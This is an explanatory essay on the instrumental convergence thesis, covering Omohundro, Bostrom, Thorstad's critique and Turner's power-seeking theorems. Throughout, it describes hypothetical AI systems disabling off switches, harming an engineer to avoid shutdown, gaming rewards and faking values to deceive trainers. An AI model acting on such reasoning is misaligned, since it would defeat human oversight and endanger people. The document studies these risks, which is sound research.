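# The instrumental convergence thesis: how experts rate it and whether accepting it settles policy

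## The thesis and the terms it uses

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of ultimate goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Staying in existence is the standard example, and gathering resources is another. Researchers who study AI risk use the thesis to explain why a very capable AI system might come into conflict with people even if nobody built it to be hostile.

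People who accept that capable agents tend to seek power disagree about policy. Some want to halt AI development, and others want to carry on with better safeguards. The thesis can seem to favor a halt, since if companies are trying to build agents that tend to seek power, perhaps governments ought to stop them. But the policy a person supports also depends on what else they believe and on what exactly they have accepted, because several words in the thesis have more definite meanings here than in ordinary speech.

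### Agents, goals and power

An agent is a system that has goals, forms beliefs about the world and chooses actions to reach its goals. A person looking for a job is an agent, and so is a robot that maps a house to clean it. A pocket calculator is not an agent, because it gives answers without choosing between actions.

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate the difference with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream and could make the same choice for either reason. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, eating them is an end in itself. If she dislikes them but wants to stay healthy, eating them is a means, and a helpful assistant would find her a healthier ice cream.

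Engineers who train an agent by trial and error usually express its goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state the agent can be in. A cleaning robot might get 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, and training adjusts the robot so that it collects more reward. The rewards can fail to match what the engineers intended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a case in which human supervisors, watching through a camera, rewarded a system for grabbing a ball with a claw. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it looked to the supervisors as if it were grasping the ball.

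An agent is misaligned when it has goals that its designers or users did not intend or would not want. Misalignment is a matter of degree. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the thesis, points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned (Thorstad, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026).

Power, in the ordinary sense, is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money is an everyday example, since it helps its owner whether she wants to travel or found a school. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) argues that, on nearly every definition of power, an AI that seeks power will avoid shutdown, because a system that cannot act has no power. Mathematical treatments define power more narrowly.

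### Omohundro's basic drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early and influential version of the idea in March 2008, in a conference talk called "The Basic AI Drives". In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he treats a system as intelligent if it tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. This applies whatever the goal is, and whether engineers built the system from neural networks or logical rules.

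His derivation starts from the possibility that such a system might change its own software or hardware. A better algorithm helps with everything the system does afterwards, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But a careless change could alter its goals, and by its present standards that would spoil everything it did afterwards. It therefore has a reason to work out exactly what its goals are. If it has more than one (playing chess and playing checkers, say), it needs some way of trading them off. Economists do this with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is.

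The next step uses a theorem from the economic theory of rational choice. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to the theorem, as Omohundro presented it, an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility or risk losing resources for no benefit. His example is a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person can drive in circles for ever, burning fuel without arriving anywhere better. Market competition and natural selection remove such weaknesses only where a rival already exploits them. A system that inspects its own design can look for every weakness in advance, so Omohundro expected self-improving AI to come ever closer to the perfectly rational agent of economic theory.

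He then asked what such an agent would do if its only goal were to win games of chess. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games if it keeps running, and there is a one-in-ten chance that an engineer will unplug it before it starts. Leaving the plug alone has an expected utility of 900 wins. If the robot could secure the plug in the time it takes to win five games, it would expect 995 wins, and a pure maximiser would do it. Now add a one-in-five risk that the engineer notices the attempt and scraps the robot. The expected number of wins from securing the plug falls to 796, below 900, so the robot leaves the plug alone, even though survival is as useful to it as before.

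Omohundro (2013) argued in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a chess robot would have a motive to kill an engineer who kept trying to unplug it, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It would also have a motive to break into computers for processing power and to rob banks for money to hire chess tutors. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that systems will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. He thought designers could counter them by building in cooperative goals, and that law enforcement could help.

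The middle of this derivation is its weak point. *AI prediction case study 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser. The theorem shows that certain patterns of preference carry a penalty, but whether a system would remove them depends on how often it expects to incur that penalty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took up Omohundro's idea four years later, made much the same point about incoherent beliefs. He argued that they do little harm to an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers or simply declines to bet.

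### Bostrom's definition and his list

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea the name and wording that most later authors use. He found the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have no urge to file a tax return, but they file one every year because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. His thesis is that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This inference moves from a claim about what is useful to a stronger claim about what agents will do, and Thorstad insists on keeping the two claims separate.

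This version requires only that the agent reason about means and ends well enough to notice what would help achieve its goals, and it does not depend on the expected utility theorem. Bostrom's list has five entries, and he qualified most of them.

Self-preservation is useful for most goals, because most goals lie at least partly in the future and an agent that still exists can keep working towards them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a well-known example in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). A robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. The incentive comes from the task itself, so nobody has to program the robot to value its own survival.

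Similar reasoning gives an agent a motive to keep its final goals unchanged. An agent that collects books will end up with more of them if it still wants them next year. Omohundro imagined an arsonist who persuades a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books, after which the agent would work against its former goal. Bostrom thought this motive was more basic than survival for software agents, because a program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive, as long as some copy has the same goals. The argument applies only to final goals, since a sensible agent revises its instrumental goals as it learns. Even a final goal may be worth changing if others can see the change. For example, an agent that verifiably adopts the goal of keeping its promises will find more partners willing to deal with it.

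Cognitive improvement helps because better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions, whatever the decisions are about. But it takes time and energy, and an agent with a reliable expert to consult may want less of it. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Better technology, the fourth entry, means a more efficient way of turning inputs into whatever the agent values. An agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants hospitals both gain from cheaper steel. The gain has to outweigh the resources and effort needed to develop the technology and learn to use it. What counts as "better" also depends on whose goals are being considered. For example, the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have been right that the looms were against their interests.

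The last instrumental goal is acquiring resources (space, time, matter and energy), which an agent can use for almost any purpose. Even an agent with a small goal may have reason to keep using more of them. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less confidence than the one before, but the agent has a reason to continue if checking has no downside for it and it has no better use for its efforts. The example depends heavily on those conditions. Bostrom acknowledged that more resources may not be worthwhile for agents without easy ways to acquire or use them, and that the presence of equally powerful rivals complicates the analysis in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

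### Why the worry needs a second thesis

Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, not wisdom or good character. An agent could be highly intelligent in this sense and care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

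One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover moral truths and be moved by them to behave well. Bostrom answered that the thesis could hold even if such truths exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them, because a system might plan very well yet lack whatever faculty full understanding requires. His reply works partly because the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely engineers are to build a dangerous one.

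Neither thesis is alarming alone. Consider a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual work, whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. The orthogonality thesis allows for such a system, but doesn't imply that it would do anything except calculate. Instrumental convergence gives it a reason to do more, because more hardware yields more digits and people might switch the hardware off. If instrumental convergence held but the orthogonality thesis were false, so that great intelligence always brought concern for others, the system might still gather resources, but it would avoid taking what people need. If both theses hold, the system could have a reason to take those resources and no concern for the people who need them. Bostrom added that an agent of this kind could behave well for as long as cooperation produced the most digits, and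 turn against people once it expected to do better without them. The two theses do not settle whether anyone will build an agent with such goals.

### Three reasons an AI might resist shutdown

The thesis predicts an instrumental wish to survive. Humans mostly have a final one too, and the two come apart when a substitute is available. Offer the coffee robot a second robot that will fetch the coffee just as reliably, and its reason to stay switched on largely disappears. An agent that valued its own existence for its own sake would turn the offer down. (The instrumental survivor might hesitate as well. Omohundro thought that a system with copies of itself would usually still protect itself, being surer of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs.)

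Training can turn a means into an end. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for opening boxes, each of which took one key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training. When the experimenters made keys outnumber boxes, the agent still collected keys competently, even though it could not use most of them.

Marklund and colleagues built a small model of how badly an agent can do when its reward function treats a means as an end. The agent moves between three states: a waiting state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1, and a goal state worth a large amount, say 1,000. It can reach the goal only through the intermediate state, and afterwards it has to wait again. If the wait lasts 100 steps on average, repeating this cycle earns about 10 per step. Now suppose the reward function wrongly gives the intermediate state 50 because it leads to the goal. The agent then maximizes its reward by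 staying in the intermediate state forever, collecting 50 per step. Its true return is −1 per step, the worst the model allows. The model is not about survival, but training that rewarded an agent for staying in operation could plausibly produce a final goal of survival in the same way.

Language models learn by predicting text, and human writing contains many stories about machines that plead for their lives. Ngo and colleagues note that some language models modify their outputs to match AI systems described in their training data. A model might therefore also plead against shutdown because it is imitating these stories, without having any plan that its survival would serve. The wording could be identical in all these cases, but only an instrumental motive would confirm the thesis.

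### A tendency with exceptions

Bostrom wrote of "many" agents and a "wide range" of goals, and exceptions are easy to describe. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and another that aims to be as unintelligent as possible. Russell proposed a more practical exception in Scientific American: a robot that wants to satisfy human values but is unsure what they are. It has a reason to leave its off switch working, because a person who reaches for the switch is probably about to prevent a mistake. The scope of the usual argument that an AI would resist shutdown is still disputed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the argument's assumptions must be developed and defended further before it can support fears of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

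The clearest exception is an agent whose only final goal is its own shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building such systems and argue that this avoids some of the dangerous effects of instrumental convergence. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) explains how such a system could still be useful. The system's developers give it a second objective to pursue if it cannot shut itself down, or promise to shut it down once it has done a reasonable job. A weak system then does the work, while an unexpectedly powerful one turns itself off.

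This removes the motive to survive, though not necessarily the others on Bostrom's list. A system determined to be shut down might cause great destruction to achieve that. It might also release other powerful AI systems beforehand to make sure its shutdown succeeded.

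## Three claims of different strength

A system that wants to be switched off is an exception, and a thesis about "many" agents can survive some exceptions. For arguments about AI risk, it matters more what the thesis implies about all the other agents. Finding power useful, seeking some of it and seeking enough of it to rule the world are different things, and authors have used the name "instrumental convergence" for more than one of them. In June 2026 Thorstad separated three claims:

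- Goal Realization: there are several things that would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: there are several things that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: there are several things that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

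Bostrom's definition combines Goal Realization with an inference to Goal Pursuit. Several later authors define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone. Thorstad quotes the philosopher Leonard Dung, for example, who defines it as the claim that certain goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations. Two experts who say they accept the thesis may therefore have accepted different claims.

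### Money and bank robbery

Thorstad applies the claims to himself. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, so Goal Realization is true of it. He also pursues money to some extent, since he hopes to be paid every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Few people rob banks, and far fewer try to gain permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is only partly because they expect to fail, and that most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

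Money is as useful to Omohundro's chess robot as it is to Thorstad, and the robot would rob banks to get it. But unlike Thorstad, who has several goals, the robot has only one.

A second goal can change whether the robot secures its plug. In the earlier example, the robot expects 900 wins if it leaves the plug alone and 995 if it secures it. Suppose now that it can secure the plug only by injuring the engineer, and that it also cares about people, so it counts an injury as equal to 1,000 lost wins. Securing the plug is then worth −5, and the robot leaves it alone. If it counted an injury as only 50 lost wins, securing the plug would be worth 945, and it would injure the engineer. Survival is equally useful for winning chess in both cases. The robot is dangerous only if it counts the injury as less than the 95 wins it would gain by securing the plug.

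In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad makes the same point about survival in general. Showing that survival helps with one of an agent's goals does not show that it helps with the whole set. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing its goals, how much weight each has and how the agent settles conflicts between them. The prediction that it will try to survive is even harder to support when survival would involve an existential catastrophe, because the catastrophe would keep the agent from achieving many of the goals it might have.

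The calculation about the plug also assumes that the robot maximises expected utility. Many arguments for the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit make a similar assumption, which Thorstad notes the philosopher Adam Bales challenged in 2025. If advanced AI systems do not optimise well-defined goals, it is less clear what they will do with things that would be useful to them. Bales's challenge applies most to Omohundro's derivation and less to Bostrom's version, which does not use the expected utility theorem. A system that plans a delivery route can notice that it needs fuel without having a utility function. Someone can also accept the challenge without thinking that AI is safe. Bales has written a paper with Richard Ngo on how machine learning could produce deceptive, power-seeking systems, and Thorstad counts it among the defences of the case for AI risk.

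### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

The step to Goal Pursuit may also fail for particular entries on Bostrom's list, such as keeping one's final goals unchanged. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require this.

The paper distinguishes means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality, since it is supposed to hold whatever an agent's ends are. In one of the paper's examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. According to the paper, she is never irrational, because when she declines she no longer has the goal of eating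 cake and so doesn't fail to take the means to any goal she has.

The obvious objection is that she was irrational on Monday. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic adapts another of its examples, about Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she knows she will lose the goal unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. The critic argues that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and must keep the goal to get one.

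Southan and his co-authors had anticipated this objection. They reply that means-rationality allows people to set themselves up to fail at a goal, provided they will no longer have the goal when they fail. The critic answers that irrationality consists in neglecting the necessary means, whether or not the agent still has the goal by then.

Much of this dispute depends on how an agent evaluates its future. Let V₀ and V₁ be its values today and tomorrow, and s₀ and s₁ the states of the world on those days. One kind of agent judges both days by its present values and maximises V₀(s₀) + V₀(s₁). Another judges each day by the values it will have then and maximises V₀(s₀) + V₁(s₁). Suppose a machine that wants paperclips makes ten a day, and could switch tonight to wanting cakes and make ten of those tomorrow. If it judges both days by its present values, keeping the goal scores 20 and switching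 scores 10. If it judges each day by that day's values, both options score 20, so it has no reason to resist the change.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the standard argument for goal preservation, which assumes that an agent acts on its present values and can foresee when an action would change them. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion added that agents that don't work this way would be very odd, because they would immediately want to give themselves goals that were very easy to achieve.

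Southan replied that the argument does not depend on any particular utility function and does not predict what agents will do. He agreed that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it. He also found it plausible that people will build AI systems that protect their own values for other reasons, perhaps because the systems resemble humans, who often protect theirs. Gandhi, for example, would presumably have refused a treatment that made him willing to commit murder. But that argument depends on assumptions about how people will build AI, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis is meant to apply even to a superintelligence unlike anything now known.

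The critics have the better case about agents that plan ahead and judge their plans by what they want now. Marian wants a blue wall when she leaves the button alone. But the paper shows that the idea of taking means to ends does not, alone, determine which values an agent will use to judge its future. An AI that changed its goals easily would not necessarily be safe either. Another commenter pointed to work by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who treats drifting goals as a danger in themselves.

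### When more resources stop helping

Thorstad grants that power is useful and asks whether agents will pursue it. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, examines the earlier question of usefulness. He accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of its goals. But he denies that trying to acquire extreme amounts of resources promotes almost every goal a superintelligent agent might have. If it did, he says, perhaps nobody should build such agents, or only governments should, or it might be time to build a bunker. He thinks such major decisions need stronger support than an intuition that more is better.

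The natural definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. But more likely than what? Sharadin's example is Artie, an academic who wants tenure. There is an 88% chance that Artie will publish regularly, which would give a 95% chance of tenure. There is a 10% chance of publishing sporadically, which would give a 75% chance, and a 2% chance of never publishing, which would give a 0.1% chance. The overall probability of tenure is

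0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.91.

If promoting a goal means raising its probability above what it was before, publishing sporadically works against Artie's goal of getting tenure, because it lowers the probability from 91% to 75%. Sharadin finds this absurd, since a few papers are much better than none. Comparing with doing nothing fails too, because doing nothing is sometimes the best way to get what one wants. His solution is to always name the alternative, so that publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

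An AI would promote almost any goal better by seeking extreme resources than by seeking none, but this makes the AI dangerous only if those are its only options. Sharadin compares this with a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. Nobody needs to avoid Brett for that reason, because he will almost never have to choose between the two.

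An agent that sought extreme resources would be far more worrying than one that sought moderate resources, but many goals don't require extreme resources. Someone who wants a stick of gum can get it as surely with one dollar as with a million, and having a million dollars would make it harder for someone to achieve the goal of belonging to the middle class.

Philosophers have also proposed that an action promotes a goal by making the world match the goal more closely. Gaining extreme resources need not promote a goal under this definition either. If an agent wants to count the sand on a beach, counting another grain brings the world closer to its goal, but becoming richer doesn't, even if the money would make counting easier later.

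One partial reply, suggested by Bostrom's example of an agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, is that extra resources can make success slightly more certain. A millionaire who found the corner shop closed could have someone fly the gum in from another town. If the extra wealth raises the probability of success at all, then having it rather than a dollar does promote the goal.

Having resources differs from trying to acquire them. Sharadin says he would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Extreme resources are harder to acquire than moderate ones, and a failed attempt can be much worse. He applies this argument even to open-ended goals such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources always seem to help. An agent that buys a few more processors may end up with more digits than one that tries to seize a data centre and gets shut down.

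This argument weakens as agents become more capable, because the risk of failure gives an agent little reason to settle for less if it is almost certain to succeed. Sharadin's other answer is that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. That is a fair criticism of a thesis about almost any goal, but developers do not choose goals at random. A company that builds an agent to increase its profits gives it an open-ended goal, however rare such goals may be among all possible ones. Replying this way means predicting what companies will build, rather than arguing that extreme resources are useful for almost any goal.

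### From some power to catastrophic power

Agents that pursue useful things to some degree are easy to find. Nearly everyone with a salary, for example, pursues money. An AI that rents one extra computer has pursued resources, and so has one that takes control of every computer in the world. Goal Pursuit covers both cases, and only Catastrophic Goal Pursuit distinguishes them.

Thorstad thinks the case for AI risk depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but he may have worded that claim more strongly than the danger requires. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the case Thorstad uses, claims only that some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. A single system that succeeded would be enough for a catastrophe. The claim about "some" systems is easier to defend than one about a wide range of agents, but it depends more on the details of real systems.

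The usual way to reach Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment. He finds versions of it in Carlsmith, in Dung, and in Ngo and Bales. It has two premises:

- Misaligned Deployment: humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned agents.
- Misaligned Disempowerment: there are several things that misaligned agents would be likely to pursue so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

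If both are true, a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why agents with different faults would all seek power, and their misalignment explains why concern for people would not hold them back.

Some evidence from small systems supports Misaligned Deployment. Engineers often reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, as with the claw that only seemed to grasp a ball. Jan Leike and colleagues described another agent, which was rewarded for having few tomatoes that looked unwatered. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

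Other agents, like the one that collected keys it could not use, learn a goal that works only in training. Researchers trained an agent to harvest trees in places where trees were plentiful, and it learned to chop them down as fast as possible. In new surroundings it kept doing this and destroyed the forest.

Developers might correct such faults if they could see them, but a complex system's goals are difficult to work out by inspection. Asking the system may not help, because a system that would never act against people and one that is waiting for a good opportunity both have a reason to say they never would. Ngo and Bales argue that misaligned systems may have an incentive to deceive people in this way.

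Thorstad accepts that faults like these will occur and that some will escape detection, but he disputes how serious they will be. If "misaligned" covers slight faults, Misaligned Deployment is very plausible, but Misaligned Disempowerment is not, because a system that slightly overvalues green tea has no evident need to overthrow anyone. If the word covers only severe faults, Misaligned Disempowerment becomes more plausible, but Misaligned Deployment needs much more evidence.

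He describes two kinds of fault that would be severe enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent regards some forms of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", an agent values something else so strongly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the badness of disempowering humanity. The agent with the bucket shows that rewards can go wrong, but it is poor evidence that a far more capable system would have either fault.

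Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would misunderstand their instructions so badly. Stuart Russell imagined an AI that, when asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives every living person tumours so that it can test many drugs at once. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he called far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer. He asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, and it refused, explaining that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. Thorstad takes this as support for Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini's argument that language models understand morality well enough to be much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal. He adds that training across a broad range of situations leaves fewer ways for a goal to generalise wrongly. Any current language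 model can explain why hoarding keys and leaving the boxes shut would be a mistake.

This is good evidence against Russell's story, in which the machine takes its instructions too literally. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility of a machine that knows what people mean but has different goals. A con artist may understand honesty very well, and a system that is intelligent in Bostrom's sense could likewise use its knowledge of morality to predict what people will object to. Both a well-meaning system and the deceptive system that Ngo and Bales describe would give the answer GPT-4o gave.

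A commenter in the LessWrong discussion gave a reason, credited to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, why training might produce such a system. It may be easier for a system to learn to fake the values its trainers want than to adopt them, so training may select for systems that fake them. If so, a better understanding of human values would not make a system safer, since it needs that understanding to fake them well.

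The same person argued that slight faults could matter greatly in a powerful AI, because even slightly wrong values might be easier to satisfy with more power. The chess robot shows how this could happen. When it counted an injury as 1,000 lost wins, it left the plug alone, because securing the plug would have gained it only 95 wins. A more capable robot might expect to win a million games if it keeps running, again with a one-in-ten chance that the engineer unplugs it first. Leaving the plug alone is then worth 900,000 wins, while securing it in the time it takes to win five games is worth 999,995. The gain of 99,995 wins outweighs an injury, even though the robot still counts an injury as 1,000 lost wins.

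Thorstad's rapid swamping can therefore come from greater ability as well as from worse values. The result depends on the robot valuing each win as much as the one before and being willing to injure someone for enough wins. It would not follow for a robot content with a few hundred wins, or for one that refused to injure people for any number of wins.

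## What the theorems about reward-maximising agents prove

Whether the chess robot injured the engineer depended on how it weighed a win against an injury. A mathematician could instead hold the robot's surroundings fixed, vary its reward function, and ask which action is best for most reward functions. If staying switched on is best for most of them, people might expect the robot to resist shutdown even if they don't know exactly what it values.

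*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, derives the tendency to seek power from the structure of the agent's environment. Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun had suggested that people who fear power-seeking machines are projecting human instincts onto them, but the derivation makes no assumptions about instincts.

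### States, rewards and patience

The theorems use a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in steps. The model has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent picks an action that takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. At every step, the agent receives the reward of the state it is in. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state.

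A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. A reward one step away counts for γ times its full value, a reward two steps away for γ² times, and so on. At γ = 0.9, collecting 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. At γ = 0.5, it is worth 2. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient, while one with γ = 0 considers only the next state.

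Turner and colleagues describe each possible future as a list of discounted visits to states. Suppose a robot starts in a room, moves to a workshop and stays there. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its list contains 1 visit to the room and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 visits to the workshop. The value of this future is the sum of each state's visits multiplied by its reward. If the reward is 0 in the room and 0.8 in the workshop, the total is 7.2. The agent's options at a state are all the lists it could bring about from there. Turner and colleagues set aside futures that are never the single best choice, such as alternating forever between two states when the agent could stay in the better one.

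### Power as an average

The authors take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they write their mathematical version of it in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from some range of possibilities, and V*_R(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent maximising R could collect from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. For the robot that moves to the workshop, it turns 7.2 back into 0.8. POWER is therefore the reward per step that an agent could get from a given state, averaged over many goals it might have.

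Now suppose the room leads to a kitchen as well as a workshop, and the robot can stay in either. Let each state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the robot can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. The room has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the only one included gave a reward of 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. The theorems therefore had to compare states in a way that did not depend on one choice of reward functions.

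### Counting by swapping rewards

They solved this by taking any reward function and swapping its numbers between the states in every possible way. Suppose a robot starts in a corridor, where it can shut down for good or enter the room that leads to the kitchen and the workshop. The robot is so patient that only where it ends up matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three final states, which are shutdown, the kitchen and the workshop.

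| Shutdown | Kitchen | Workshop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room |

The robot shuts down only when shutdown has the highest reward, so it chooses the room in four of the six orderings. If the room led to ten final states instead of two, the share would rise to 10/11. Any other distinct rewards would give the same result, because only their order matters here.

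The result also depends on how much weight the robot gives future reward. At γ = 0 it compares only the reward for shutdown with the reward for the room itself, so the orderings split evenly between the two, however many places the room leads to.

When Turner and colleagues write that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that if you take any reward function and swap its rewards among states in every possible way, it holds for at least as many of the resulting versions as it fails for. This is weaker than it sounds, because the 2021 theorems do not determine how large the majority is. The share of versions for which it holds is a probability only if every version is equally likely. They acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some versions than others.

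### What the theorems assume

The general theorems compare the options open to an agent from different states. Suppose every future open from state A matches one open from state B, once the labels of some pairs of states are swapped. Then B has at least as much POWER as A for most reward functions, at every discount rate. A related theorem shows that moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be optimal, provided that the agent can reach the states in question only by making that choice.

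Shutdown is an easy case, because an agent that has shut down has only one future. Turner and colleagues prove that, for perfectly patient agents, most reward functions make it best to avoid staying forever in any particular state if there are others the agent could stay in. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who moves left into a ghost dies, while other directions leave thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them don't resemble the game's usual score.

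An action that leads to more power is not always optimal. In a small environment from the paper, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second action is still optimal with probability 2/3, because a state from which more states can be reached can be a detour on the way to most of them.

The theorems also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy. The authors acknowledge that trained systems rarely do. The model also leaves out training. Its agent has a reward function and maximises it, but a trained system may learn a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded, as the agent that hoarded keys did.

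The theorems do not cover conflict with other agents either. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources in ways that harm other agents, but they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

In Thorstad's terms, the theorems support a form of Goal Realization, because they identify environments in which staying switched on serves most variants of any reward function. Establishing Goal Pursuit also requires knowing which reward functions real agents are likely to have. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues more generally that results that depend on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give Bostrom's thesis only limited support.

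### Agents that do not choose optimally

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an earlier formal treatment of convergent goals, including resource acquisition, in 2016. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad groups it with the work of Turner and his successors, although Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a different model.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the requirement that agents choose optimally with retargetability, which means that changing a decision procedure's settings, such as the rewards for each outcome, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose that each setting that sends Pac-Man into the ghost can be matched with n settings that keep him alive, and that no two deadly settings share a match. The settings that keep him alive then outnumber the deadly ones by at least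 n to 1. If the only possible outcomes are the ghost, a cherry and an apple, n is 2, so four of the six possible reward orderings again keep him alive. This result gives the size of the majority, which the earlier theorems left open.

One of the theorems covers agents that learn by trying out actions, and even an agent that ignores its settings and picks an outcome at random. The random agent counts as tending to seek power because two of its three outcomes require it to stay alive, even though it has no preference for survival. Here "tends to seek power" describes the available outcomes, and not necessarily anything the agent is trying to do.

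Turner and Tadepalli also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. An early learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing its rewards could not send it to another. Go-Explore, which explores far better, is much easier to redirect. They speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will therefore produce agents that seek power in the real world under most reward settings. They say their results are not worrying if the AI shares human interests, and do not apply if its decisions are not retargetable. They are also less concerned about systems that people can redirect towards different immediate actions but not towards different final outcomes.

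### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Thorstad raises three objections to using the 2021 theorems in arguments for catastrophe. One is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as trying to disempower people. An agent might keep itself running to save whales. Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean being in a good position to achieve one's goals, which an agent devoted to helping humanity would also want. Thorstad thinks resistance to shutdown matters later in the argument. If a system were already trying to disempower people, its resistance would explain why they could not switch it off.

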